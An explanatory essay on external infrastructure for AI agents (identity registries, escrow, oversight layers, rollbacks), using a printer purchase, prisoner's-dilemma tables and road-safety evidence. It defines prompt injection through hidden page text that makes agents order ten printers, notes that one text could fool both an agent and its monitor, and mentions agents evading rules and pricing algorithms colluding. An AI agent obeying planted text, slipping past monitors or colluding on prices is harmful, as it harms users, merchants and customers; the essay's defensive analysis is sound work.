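# Agent Infrastructure: External Protocols for AI Agents and the Case for Building Them Alongside Better Agents

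## What agent infrastructure is

Agent infrastructure consists of technical systems and shared protocols outside AI agents that shape how those agents deal with people, online services and one another. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions, such as making phone calls or buying goods online, in open-ended settings. Examples of agent infrastructure would include a registry that links each agent to a responsible company and an escrow service that holds one agent's payment until the other side's goods arrive. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) proposed the concept in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* and argued that such systems will be as indispensable to large numbers of interacting agents as HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, is to the internet.

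### A printer purchase between two agents

A small purchase illustrates most of the vocabulary. A user asks an AI agent to buy a printer for $200. The merchant has its own AI agent, which answers questions about stock, quotes prices and takes orders. The two agents exchange messages to agree on a printer model and a delivery date, and then the user's agent pays.

Each agent is built around a large language model, a program that learned from huge amounts of text to produce text in response to text. The model needs other software to take actions such as buying something. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes this software. A harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model, while a scaffold adds things like memory and access to particular services. Together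 they run a loop in which the model plans a step, the harness carries it out, and the model receives the outcome and plans again. Reid and colleagues define an agent by this loop and call a system without it a workflow or a prompt.

Agents act through tools, which are software they can call, such as a search engine or a payment service. An agent's counterparties are the people, services and other agents it deals with. When a user's agent deals with a merchant's agent, each is the other's counterparty. An agent's tools and counterparties make up its environment.

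Thousands of customers may use the same shopping agent at once. Each running copy, with its own user, history, memory and tools, is an agent instance. A merchant has reason to tell instances apart, because one may serve an honest buyer and another a thief with a stolen card, even though the same company made both.

Finally, the two agents need a protocol, a shared set of rules for the form, order and meaning of the messages between them. A browser and a shop's website can exchange encrypted card details without prior arrangement because both follow HTTPS. Google introduced the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which lets agents find one another and hand over tasks. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from the AI company Anthropic, connects agents to tools and data.

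Agents already buy things, mostly from ordinary shops. In November 2026 OpenAI launched a wallet that lets an agent pay, with the user's approval, without having the user's card details. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), shops must also make sure that their websites don't block agents by accident and that their payment and risk systems recognise legitimate purchases by agents. Some shops block agents on purpose. Amazon is one of them, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026).

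### The definition and its edges

Under Chan and colleagues' definition, agent infrastructure consists of technical systems and "shared protocols" that are "external to agents". They must also be "designed to mediate and influence" how agents interact with and affect their environments.

Whether something is "external" depends on where the agent ends. Chan and colleagues count the model and whatever gives it basic functions, including memory and scaffolding, as part of the agent. Tools and counterparties are external. This boundary is logical and need not follow the hardware. Several instances can run on the same chip, and a system that checks one of them could run on the same server and still be external to it.

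In the definition, "shared" describes only the protocols, because two parties can communicate only if they follow the same rules. Chan and colleagues also count technical systems used only within one company as infrastructure, such as one a manager might use to review the actions of employees' agents.

"Designed to mediate" limits the term to systems whose purpose is to shape agents' dealings with others. Many things affect what agents do, such as electricity prices and slow web pages, but few have that purpose. The most important exclusions are memory systems and cloud computing. No agent could buy a printer without them, but Chan and colleagues leave them out because they only make the agent run. They still expect agent infrastructure to often build on such systems or modify them.

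Existing technology can serve as agent infrastructure. OpenID, a standard for confirming who a user is, could become part of a protocol that ties users to their agents. Similarly, a website might detect visitors who click faster than people usually do, then monitor them more closely or give them fewer functions. Chan and colleagues regard this as effectively a separate channel for agents, even without a new interface.

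Chan and colleagues class agent infrastructure as a kind of adaptation intervention, meaning one that changes something other than the capabilities of an AI system. Laws, regulatory action, civic initiatives and protective uses of AI, such as a company having an agent search for security holes, are also adaptation interventions, but they are not agent infrastructure.

Legal rules are not themselves agent infrastructure. For example, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British competition and consumer regulator, warns in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that businesses are responsible if an AI agent they use does something illegal. This rule doesn't help a customer find out which business was behind the agent that sold them a faulty printer. A registry could, and it would be infrastructure. Infrastructure also depends on rules, because, as Chan and colleagues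 concede, linking an agent to a person leaves open how to divide the liability.

Researchers don't yet agree on what the term covers. Reid and colleagues reserve "infrastructure for agents" for identity registries, shared logging, reputation systems and payment systems. They place communication protocols, which would include A2A, in a layer underneath called the "substrate", the shared medium through which agents interact. A2A counts as infrastructure under the broader definition used by Chan and colleagues, which is more useful here because communication protocols also shape what agents can do to one another.

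### Changing the agent or changing its surroundings

Unlike infrastructure, a system-level intervention changes the AI system itself. A developer can train a finished model further on selected examples (fine-tuning), give it written instructions (prompting), try to remove something it has learned (unlearning), or filter the data before training starts. Most AI safety research focuses on these interventions. In the journal version of their paper, Chan and colleagues call this focus "useful, but insufficient".

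To explain the contrast they compare agents with two older fields.

| Field | System-level interventions | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of AI agents | Fine-tuning, prompting, unlearning, filtering of training data | A protocol for forgetting confidential information from an interaction; technologies for certifying agents; separate interfaces for agents |
| Traffic safety | Driver training programmes | Traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes, camera-enforced speed limits |
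| Health | Medication, exercise | Hospitals, emergency response systems, parks for exercise |

Chan and colleagues develop the analogy in the traffic row. Human drivers stand in for AI agents, and driver training corresponds to fine-tuning. A roundabout corresponds to a protocol or an interface because it affects every car that enters, regardless of how the driver was trained. They also use the example of licence plates. A plate and a registry connect a car to a person, and agents currently have no general equivalent.

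Chan and colleagues describe the two columns of interventions as often complementary. A park, for example, does little for a person's health unless they exercise. Similarly, in the first row, a protocol for forgetting confidential information operates between agents, but it works only if each agent deletes what it received, which depends on how the agent was built. A fair comparison between infrastructure and better agents therefore has to account for how much of the infrastructure's effect comes from agents that were already good enough to comply.

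### Three functions and nine types

Chan and colleagues sort agent infrastructure by function. Attribution infrastructure links actions, properties and other information to particular agents, users or companies. Interaction infrastructure shapes how agents deal with their environments, and response infrastructure detects and remedies harmful actions. They propose nine types of infrastructure across these three categories.

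| Function | Type | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Identity binding | Verifies a legal identity and links it to an agent or its actions, not necessarily in public |
| Attribution | Certification | Makes, verifies and revokes claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use |
| Attribution | Agent IDs | Give each agent instance a unique identifier, which can carry its certificates |
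| Interaction | Agent channels | Separate agents' traffic with a digital service from all other traffic |
| Interaction | Oversight layers | Detect when an action needs review and let someone intervene |
| Interaction | Inter-agent communication | Supplies the rules and systems by which agents send one another messages |
| Interaction | Commitment devices | Make a promise costly or impossible to break, as escrow does |
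| Response | Incident reporting | Collects reports of harmful or potentially harmful events, from agents as well as people |
| Response | Rollbacks | Void or undo what an agent has done |

Chan and colleagues call the catalogue incomplete, and they deliberately leave out diffuse effects of agents, such as widespread unemployment. Some of the nine types already existed in part when they wrote. Several software frameworks for building agents included some form of oversight layer, and banks have long been able to void fraudulent payments. Other types were closer to research proposals. For instance, nobody had a general way to trace one agent's activity across several unrelated services.

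### A monitor around one's own agent

It is hard to say whether a monitor that a developer runs around its own agent counts as agent infrastructure. OpenAI ran one for Operator, its agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. The system card for the o3 version of Operator, a document about the product's risks and safeguards, lists the monitor among several defences against prompt injection. In that attack, someone plants text, for example on a web page, that reaches the agent as if it were an instruction. OpenAI made the model itself more resistant to such text. The monitor checked the current screenshot and paused the agent if it detected suspicious activity. Users also had to confirm final actions, and on high-risk sites such as email the agent ran only in a "Watch Mode".

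Making the model more resistant is a system-level intervention. The monitor looks like an oversight layer, which Chan and colleagues describe as a monitoring system with an interface that lets someone intervene. Chan's later *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* uses "infrastructure" more loosely, to include such monitoring systems as well as limited permissions, undo functions and sandboxes that preview an agent's actions. Chan expects agent developers to build these because customers prefer agents they can control.

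There is also a case for treating the monitor as part of the agent. OpenAI supplied the two as one product. Reid and colleagues place approval checkpoints in the harness, which they treat as part of the agent, and Chan and colleagues themselves count scaffolding as part of the agent. If a developer built the monitor into that software, it would be internal to the agent under either definition.

A separate monitor probably counts as agent infrastructure, because it acts on what the agent does without altering the model, and the definition does not require technical systems to be shared. But it is a limited kind of infrastructure. A merchant's agent cannot see the monitor or check that it is switched on, and gains no claim against anyone if the monitor fails. A certificate that counterparties could verify would let the merchant confirm that the monitor is running.

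The claim that infrastructure matters as much as better agents depends heavily on whether every developer's own safeguards count as infrastructure. If they do, a good deal of infrastructure already exists as product features, and its successes are hard to tell apart from those of a well-made agent. There is much less to assess if the term covers only systems that counterparties can rely on.

### What training leaves open in the printer sale

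Better training can address some of what could go wrong with the $200 printer purchase. If the user's agent orders a scanner by mistake, or the merchant's agent invents a feature the printer lacks, the remedy is a more reliable agent. But suppose both agents are as good as their developers can make them.

Payment is still a difficulty. Present payment systems assume that a human being is clicking "buy" on a trusted website, as the documentation of *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, an open protocol for purchases by agents, points out. Its first three questions, about authority, intent and accountability, all arise in the printer sale, and others arise beside them:

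- The merchant's agent cannot tell whether the user authorised this particular purchase. An honest agent and a thief's agent can send exactly the same message, so the honesty of the first is no evidence to the merchant.
- A genuine order may still differ from what the user wanted. The merchant never saw the user's instructions and has nothing to compare the order with.
- If the transaction turns out to be fraudulent or simply wrong, the loss could fall on the user, the developer of the agent, the merchant, the card issuer or the payment processor.
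- The user's agent has to decide whether the seller is real. One person can create many false identities to mislead a network, which security researchers call a Sybil attack, and a fake shop could arrive with a crowd of fake satisfied customers.
- Somebody has to go first. A buyer who pays in advance may never receive the printer, and a merchant who ships in advance may never receive the money. Both agents might fully intend to perform, but neither can observe the other's intention.
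- The product page may contain hidden text that instructs visiting agents to order ten printers. Training lowers the chance that this works. Once it has worked, training does nothing to cancel the nine surplus printers, and the merchant may resist a reversal, because orders that can disappear make demand hard to predict.
- The company that runs the seller's agent may never learn that anything went wrong. Chan and colleagues note that the later effects of an agent's actions can be invisible to its deployer, so unless the buyer's side has somewhere to report the hidden text, it can stay on the page for the next agent to read.

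## The theoretical case for acting outside the agent

More reliable agents would leave several problems in the printer sale unsolved, and the argument for agent infrastructure generalises from problems like these. No single author sets out the whole argument, but its parts are scattered through recent work on AI governance and fit together as follows:

1. Agents come from many makers.
2. Counterparties cannot inspect an agent's training.
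3. An agent's good behaviour does not settle who answers for harm.
4. Some bad outcomes follow from incentives, even when each agent serves its user well.
5. Limiting an agent's interactions limits its effects.

Therefore, systems outside agents can prevent or repair some harms that better training would leave in place.

This conclusion is modest. It leaves open how large those harms are, and whether anyone will build systems that work.

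### What better training leaves open

A safeguard inside one company's agent does not constrain another company's agent. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) expected this problem to grow as training gets cheaper. In 2020, the computing power to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 used. These figures are old and count models rather than agents, but they probably understate the number of agent makers, because many companies build agents on models that someone else trained. Some developers also release models without safeguards, and small teams can often strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

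Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI as a chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, and that use causes initial harm and then further damage. Developers can change what they build and who gets it, while societal adaptation takes the capability and its spread as given and reduces the expected damage. Adaptation can make harmful use harder or costlier (avoidance), stop the use from succeeding (defence) or limit the damage afterwards (remedy). It also spares some good uses that would be lost by restricting the capability itself. For example, removing all knowledge of virology from a model would make it less helpful to medical students as well as terrorists.

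As a form of adaptation, agent infrastructure can support avoidance, defence and remedy. Identity binding helps with avoidance because it makes a scammer easier to punish, a shop's separate channel for agents can serve as defence, and a rollback is a remedy. The fit is imperfect because Bernardi and colleagues class a developer's filter on a model's inputs and outputs as a change to the AI's capabilities. By their scheme, OpenAI's monitor for Operator would probably count as part of making a better agent.

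Outsiders also have little chance of checking how a company trained its agent. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that companies build the most advanced models behind trade secret law and confidentiality agreements. A regulator can buy a car and crash it to test its safety, but one who tests a model over the internet may not be able to tell which model answered or whether the company changed it afterwards. A merchant with a few seconds to accept a $200 order can check much less. This matters most where the agent's results are hard to check. Code is easier, because, as Chan and colleagues note, a customer who knows nothing about a programming agent can still run the code it delivers.

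When an agent causes harm, the user is the obvious person to hold responsible, but Hadfield asks how anyone else would find out who the user is. To sue, a claimant needs the defendant's name and address. Companies register and name someone to receive legal papers, so a claimant doesn't have to track down the shareholders. Agents have no equivalent. This mattered little in mid-2025, because users of agents such as Operator still had to enter their own name and card details for each purchase. It matters more once users leave agents to act alone for days.

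Incentives can also cause trouble, even when nobody makes a mistake. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) discusses users who can choose how their agents bargain. A stubborn agent gets better terms from a flexible one, so each user has a reason to make their agent stubborn. Two stubborn agents may then walk away from a deal that would have helped both users, even though each agent did what its user wanted.

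Similar problems arise in larger groups. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites early experiments in which more capable agents negotiated better deals for their users. If that holds in real markets, people with weaker agents will repeatedly lose out, even though the stronger agents are working as intended. The paper also mentions the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading programs probably worsened a sudden fall in share prices. According to Hadfield and Koh, the crash wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

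Testing agents one at a time could miss such effects. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, warn that the properties of individual agents may not predict what a group of them will do. Harm caused by a large group may also be hard to trace to anyone in particular.

There may also be no single organisation that can fix the problem. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share a set of rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. Only the first setting lets one organisation change every agent. In the printer sale, the developer of the user's agent cannot retrain the merchant's agent.

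The remaining premise, about limits, is close to a truism, since an agent that can deal with fewer people and services can do less damage. Hadfield describes a practical version in which the law requires everyone who deals with an agent to check that its registration is valid. A government could then cut off most of the agent's economic value by revoking its registration, even while the agent was still running. How well this "off-switch" works depends on how reliably those parties check.

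Limits also have drawbacks. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues consider separating markets for AI agents from the human economy so that a crash in one doesn't spread to the other. They concede that a completely sealed market would be useless, because agents are valuable only if their work reaches people. Partial separation is difficult too, because each company gains from letting its own agents deal with the human economy, and no company controls how connected the two become overall.

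### How a deposit changes the incentives

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in economics, shows how an external rule can change what two agents do without changing the agents themselves. Each agent chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the printer sale, cooperating could mean keeping to the deal and defecting could mean cheating. Each number is the value of an outcome to an agent's own user.

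| | The other agent cooperates | The other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

Defecting gets an agent's user more in both columns (5 instead of 3, and 1 instead of 0). Two agents that each do the best they can for their users will therefore both defect. Each user gets 1, although both would have got 3 if the agents had cooperated.

Now suppose that each agent first hands a deposit *d* to an escrow service, which returns the deposit unless it detects that the agent defected. The service detects a defection with probability *p*, so defecting now costs an agent *pd* on average.

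| | The other agent cooperates | The other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 − *pd* | 1 − *pd* |

If the other agent cooperates, cooperating is better when 3 > 5 − *pd*, which means *pd* > 2. If the other agent defects, cooperating is better when 0 > 1 − *pd*, which means *pd* > 1. So when *pd* > 2, cooperating is better whatever the other agent does.

The deposit needed depends on how often the service detects defections. If it catches half of them (*p* = 0.5), the deposit must be greater than 4. If it catches one in ten, the deposit must be greater than 20. If it catches none, *pd* is zero and no deposit works.

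When the deposit is slightly too small, with *pd* between 1 and 2, each agent does better by defecting if the other cooperates and by cooperating if the other defects.

A developer could also try to get cooperation through training. Suppose an agent adds the other user's payoff, multiplied by a weight *w*, to its own user's payoff. Against a cooperating agent, it compares 3 + 3*w* for cooperating with 5 for defecting, so it cooperates if *w* is greater than two-thirds. Against a defecting agent, it compares 5*w* with 1 + *w*, so a weight above one-quarter is enough. An agent that valued the merchant's gains at 70% of its own user's would therefore always cooperate. Few users would want it, because a merchant's agent without the same training could take 5 and leave them with 0. The merchant also couldn't verify the weight. With a deposit, neither side needs to know how the other's agent was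 made.

The deposit also requires someone to establish whether the printer arrived and worked. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out an agreement automatically. These contracts are useless for agreements about the physical world unless they have a reliable source of information about it.

A deposit also deters only an agent that responds to the prospect of losing money. Hadfield and Koh warn that developers can't be sure what their agents are optimising for. An agent that ignores losses, or misjudges *p*, might defect however large the deposit. So this infrastructure is reliable only if the agent is already fairly good.

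Records of past behaviour could replace deposits, since an agent with a bad record would lose future trade. But records have the same detection problem. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by the economist Pei in which players can manipulate their own records. In that model, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players, though players with a medium lifespan can sometimes sustain it.

### Necessary, as important as better agents, or urgent

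Three claims about agent infrastructure are easy to confuse but need different support: that it is necessary, that it matters as much as better agents, and that people should build it now.

The claim that infrastructure is necessary has the strongest support. Training cannot give an agent a legal address, and a deposit needs someone outside the agents to hold it. But this shows only that agents need *some* external system, which could be an existing one. Courts, company registers and card networks may be enough as long as every purchase is made in a person's name and on their card.

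Hadfield argues that they won't be enough for agents that act with much less supervision. Private schemes can't fill the whole gap, because they bind only their members and the parties to a transaction. If two agents in the same scheme make a deal that damages an outsider's business, the scheme owes the outsider nothing. Hadfield therefore concludes that agents need a public register.

It is harder to show by argument alone that infrastructure matters *as much as* better agents, because that is a claim about amounts. The best theoretical support is the idea of layered defences. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers: market design, baseline safety of each agent, monitoring and oversight, and regulation. They expect no single measure to be enough, but think the layers could be robust together if they mostly fail for different reasons.

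Suppose agents attempt 100 harmful actions and external safeguards stop 90 of them, so 10 succeed. Training that halves the attempts would leave 5 successes, and so would safeguards that halve the share getting through. On these assumptions, neither approach is more important in principle, and the better investment is whichever is cheaper to improve. The calculation breaks down if one flaw defeats both layers. For example, if an agent and its monitor run on the same model, the same hidden text might fool both.

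Tomašev and colleagues call market design the "primary layer", which seems to rank infrastructure first. They also give a reason to worry about infrastructure. They think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of specialised agents rather than a single system. For example, one agent might find a company's filings, another extract the figures and another analyse them, together producing a financial report that none could produce alone.

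Communication protocols such as MCP and A2A make this kind of teamwork easier. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the spread of these protocols may drive general capability as much as improvements in individual agents do. That would bring danger as well as benefit, because groups of agents could gain untested abilities before anyone has built safeguards.

AI researchers, developers and government institutes who met in Singapore in May 2026 also gave no ranking. Their consensus on AI safety research priorities, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, added "societal resilience" to the previous year's three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment. Growing misuse and malfunctions had convinced the contributors that prevention was not enough. They placed agent infrastructure under resilience and said that even competitors share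 an interest in common standards, because such standards work only if the industry adopts them widely.

The Singapore contributors also argued that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods but lacked strong enough incentives to use them. If so, neither better agents nor new protocols would have been the main remedy for those incidents.

The urgency claim rests largely on early choices being hard to reverse. A company that leaves a popular protocol loses contact with everyone still using it, and Chan and colleagues add that it may not benefit from leaving until enough others have left too. Older internet protocols have had this problem. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues expect that without deliberate design, a vast agent economy closely connected to the human one will emerge by accident. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant,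 so people will often be unable to step in once something goes wrong.

There is a more specific reason to build separate agent channels soon. When Chan and colleagues wrote, agents struggled with websites designed for people, so they had reason to use a simpler channel. As agents get better at using ordinary websites, they have less reason to use a channel where a service can monitor or block them.

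In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) argues that institutions are easiest to design before patterns of behaviour harden. Ruan drew up a checklist of 64 functions from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory of what every society needs. OpenClaw, an open-source ecosystem of agents that interact across the internet, had at most 19% of them, or between 17% and 30% under other assumptions. It had technical infrastructure but almost no active governance or shared values. The percentage is useful only if Parsons's theory applies to software. Ruan also found the same imbalance in MCP, A2A and other protocols from many independent teams, which is stronger evidence and suggests that waiting won't correct it. Companies' incentives may explain part of the imbalance.

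Chan and colleagues themselves, however, make a good case for delaying some types of infrastructure. Commitment devices are most useful once agents can negotiate and carry out complex agreements, so work on them could wait. Agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, whereas oversight layers and rollbacks help the first company that adopts them. The case for delay has weakened since 2025 because agents now pay for goods, but it hasn't disappeared.

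The difficulty of reversing early choices is also a reason for caution, because a standard designed around today's agents could become entrenched and suit later agents poorly. This makes steps that commit nobody to a detailed design more attractive. Hadfield proposes one such step for the most advanced AI models, a national register that would impose no safety standard. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, about a model's size, training data, test results and known risks. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could still agree on the register, because it would help settle their disagreement.

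### Objections and replies

Better agents may make external rules redundant. Two programs that can read each other's code can cooperate without a deposit if each follows the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". Neither side would gain by switching programs, because the other program would then defect. Moshe Tennenholtz, whom Hadfield and Koh cite, showed in 2004 that such programs can sustain cooperation even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

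But each program needs assurance that the code it reads is the code the other side is running. Companies keep their models secret and can replace them at any time, so a trusted party would have to certify the code, and certification is another kind of infrastructure. Better agents may also be better at evading rules. Ruan concedes that agents under competitive pressure may treat institutions as obstacles to get around. Experiments are needed to find out whether more capable agents need fewer rules in practice.

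The people who run the infrastructure may also design it badly or for their own benefit. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies that depend on advertising might favour protocols that make it hard for agents to block adverts. They also cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. A bad certificate can be worse than none because it attracts dishonest businesses that want to appear trustworthy.

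The deposit example shows how much accuracy matters. Suppose the escrow service also takes the deposit from a cooperating agent by mistake, with probability *q*, and keeps the money. Cooperating is then the best choice whatever the other agent does only if (*p* − *q*)*d* > 2. When both agents cooperate, each user gets 3 − *qd* on average, which must be more than the 1 each would get if there were no deposits and both agents defected. Both conditions can hold only if *p* > 2*q*, meaning that a defecting agent must be more than twice as likely as a cooperating one to lose its deposit. A service that keeps the deposits it takes has a motive to let *q* rise.

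The usual reply is to supervise whoever runs the system. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government would set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to work out the technical requirements. AI companies would choose among these regulators, and each regulator would have to keep showing the government that its methods achieve the outcome. That requirement could have exposed a certifier that didn't check anything. But the government must be able to measure the outcome, and Hadfield starts from the premise that governments know too little about AI.

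Cooperation among agents can also harm everyone else. Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma are shops, and "cooperate" means keeping prices high. By the same mathematics, a deposit greater than 4 with a 50% chance of detection now sustains a cartel, and customers pay higher prices. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this risk for commitment devices in general.

Refusing to build commitment devices wouldn't protect the customers, though. Hadfield and Koh describe simulations in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without any formal agreement, and they cite evidence from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived there in 2017. A register and shared records might help a competition authority find the companies involved. But this argument holds only if someone represents the outsiders when the rules are written, because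 an escrow service that answers only to the two shops has no reason to refuse their deposit.

Finally, infrastructure does not settle liability. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) observe that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it the legal authority to make a contract. A merchant with perfect records of the printer order might still not know whom to sue.

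The law is unsettled here. Hadfield and Koh note that few legal systems hold people liable for acts they could not have foreseen, which could excuse a user who gave an agent only a general instruction. Blycha and colleagues, citing mainly Australian and English cases, argue instead that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have made this kind of harm foreseeable, even if nobody could predict the particular mistake. They leave open the question of strict liability, under which whoever deploys an agent would be liable regardless of fault.

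The objection is correct, but it doesn't count against building infrastructure, because any answer to the liability question will depend on that infrastructure. If legislators make the user or the developer liable, claimants need a register to find them. Blycha and colleagues, who propose their own registration system, add that businesses facing strict liability would need a way to manage and insure the risk, or they might not use agents.

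Hadfield thinks there is a reasonable chance that the law will eventually let agents sue and be sued in their own name, as companies can. Such an agent would need its own assets or insurance to pay a claim. Those assets would work much like the deposit in the example, with a court in place of the escrow service. Claimants would still need a public record to identify which agent to sue.

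## What road safety research says about the traffic analogy

Chan and colleagues compare AI agents with drivers to explain a distinction, not as evidence. But the comparison suggests that if rebuilding roads has prevented more harm than training drivers, changing agents' surroundings might prevent more harm than training agents. Researchers have tested the claim about roads for decades. Whether their findings apply to agents depends on how much agents resemble drivers.

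### Driving courses

*Strong evidence that advanced and remedial driver education does not reduce road traffic crashes*, a systematic review from the research network Cochrane, covers 24 randomised trials of courses for licensed drivers. Twenty tested remedial courses for drivers with poor records. In the 15 trials that reported crashes, people who took a course had 0.98 times the crash risk of people who didn't (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.01). So the courses might have prevented about 4% of crashes at best, and might have prevented none. Only four trials reported crashes with injuries, and their combined result (relative risk 1.12, interval 0.88 to 1.41) is too imprecise to show whether the courses affected the risk of those crashes.

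The trials were poor, all but one were American, and the reviewers last searched for trials in October 2005. They also found signs of publication bias, which arises when disappointing results go unpublished. This bias usually makes a treatment look better than it is, so it gives no reason to think the courses worked. Because some of the results drew on nearly 300,000 people, the reviewers felt they could rule out even modest benefits.

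Courses for learners have done no better. Roberts and colleagues (2001) reviewed trials of driver education in schools. In one trial, 27.5% of the students who took the course had a crash as a driver, compared with 26.7% of the others. The courses also led teenagers to get their licences earlier, so they were at risk of crashing for longer. Similarly, an AI agent that makes fewer mistakes per purchase may still do more damage in total if its user lets it make many more purchases.

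Some researchers are slightly more hopeful. *Learning to Drive Safely* summarises a review by Peck, who thought conventional courses might reduce crashes per driver by 0% to 5% in the first 6 to 12 months. US states that require training as part of broader licensing laws have lower crash rates, but according to *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training*, no rigorous controlled study has shown that the training is the reason. That paper sets out the plan for a randomised trial with 999 learners in Pennsylvania.

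All this research concerns extra instruction for people who could already drive or would probably have learned anyway. Nobody compared trained drivers with people who had never learned to steer. The closest equivalent for agents is another round of fine-tuning on a model that already works. The research therefore provides little evidence about the value of the training that makes an agent competent in the first place.

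### Roundabouts and speed cameras

Studies of roundabouts usually compare a junction's crashes before and after its conversion. This can overstate the benefit, because authorities may choose to rebuild a junction after an unusually bad year. Some of that year's crashes were probably due to bad luck, so the number would have fallen even if nobody had touched the junction, an effect called regression to the mean.

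For the National Academies' *Roundabouts in the United States* (2007), researchers studied 55 conversions and corrected for this error with a method called empirical Bayes. With one year of data, the method estimates a junction's underlying number of crashes per year, *m*, as follows:

*m* = *wx* + (1 − *w*)*P*, where *w* = *P* / (*P* + 1/*k*)

Here *x* is the number of crashes in the year before conversion, *P* is the usual number at similar junctions with the same traffic, and *k* measures how much similar junctions differ. The more they differ, the more weight the junction's own record gets.

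Suppose similar junctions average 5 crashes a year, and one junction has 11 in the year before it becomes a roundabout. If *k* is 0.2, as it was for one group of junctions in Maryland, then *w* is 0.5 and *m* is 8. If the roundabout has 6 crashes in its first year, the raw fall is 45% (from 11 to 6), but the corrected fall is 25% (from 8 to 6).

The falls remain large after this correction. *Crash and injury reduction following installation of roundabouts in the United States* (Retting, Persaud and colleagues, 2001) used the same method on 24 junctions. *Sikkerhedseffekter af rundkørsler* (Trafitec, 2023), a Danish study, also allows for regression to the mean and general trends in road safety. *Road safety effects of roundabouts* (Elvik, 2017) combined 154 estimates from 44 studies and found only weak signs of publication bias.

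| Study | Evidence | All crashes | Injuries | Most serious outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retting and colleagues | 24 US junctions | −38% | −76% (injury crashes) | About −90% (fatal and incapacitating crashes) |
| National Academies | 55 US junctions | −35% | −76% (injury crashes) | No separate figure |
| Trafitec | 332 Danish junctions | −27% | −60% (injuries) | −87% (deaths) |
| Elvik | 44 studies | No overall figure | About −40% (injury crashes) | About −65% (fatal crashes) |

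Roundabouts don't help everywhere. Ten of the American junctions had previously required every driver to stop before entering. After conversion, they had 93 crashes, compared with the 89 the researchers would have expected without it. In Wisconsin, injury crashes rose at 19 of the 56 sites in TOPS Lab's *Safety Evaluation of Wisconsin Roundabouts Phase 3 Executive Summary* (2021). The benefit to cyclists also depends on design. Jensen (2017), in *Safe roundabouts for cyclists*, studied 255 single-lane roundabouts in Denmark and found that those with a high central island or separate cycle paths were safer for cyclists than ordinary junctions, whatever the speed limit.

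The junctions where everyone already stopped are the most instructive exception for agent infrastructure, because a new system may add little where an older one already works. For example, an escrow service might not help much where card companies already refund cheated buyers.

The evidence for speed cameras is more consistent but comes from weaker studies. Cochrane's *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic crashes, injuries and deaths?* found 28 studies that measured crashes, and all 28 reported a fall. Near the cameras, fatal and serious crashes fell by 11% to 44%. The reviewers rated the studies as moderate in quality at best and found them too different to combine into an overall estimate.

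A roundabout makes every driver turn, while a speed camera only records speeding, so it changes the behaviour of drivers who care about fines, and it needs number plates and a register to find them. Much agent infrastructure resembles the camera. Agent IDs, incident reports and the deposit in the prisoner's dilemma all depend on someone responding to consequences. A spending limit that a bank enforces is closer to a roundabout, because it applies whether or not the agent responds to consequences.

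The 76% for roundabouts and the 2% for driving courses aren't directly comparable, because a roundabout affects one junction while a course could affect every journey the driver makes. If a city converts the junctions where 5% of its injury crashes happen, a 76% fall at those junctions reduces the city's total by less than 4%. These studies also don't compare costs. The research still favours changing roads over giving drivers extra lessons, because the best estimate of the courses' effect is close to zero, but the advantage is smaller than the percentages suggest.

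### Designing for mistakes

Some road agencies now plan for drivers' mistakes. Their "Safe System" approach aims to design roads, vehicles and speed limits so that an ordinary mistake doesn't kill or seriously injure anyone. The US Department of Transportation made this approach the core of its national strategy in 2022. Its version has five elements: safer people, safer vehicles, safer speeds, safer roads and care after a crash. The National Academies' *A Guide to Applying the Safe System Approach to Transportation Planning* (2025) calls for redundancy, so that one protection still works when another fails.

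Much of the approach is based on physics. The risk of death rises with the kinetic energy of a crash, which grows with the square of speed. Slowing a car from 50 to 30 km/h removes 64% of its energy. Deaths at the Danish roundabouts fell much more than crashes did, probably because drivers kept making mistakes but at lower speeds. But the evidence for that explanation is incomplete. The National Academies researchers tried to predict crashes at American roundabouts from drivers' speeds, and found a clear relationship only for crashes between vehicles approaching the roundabout.

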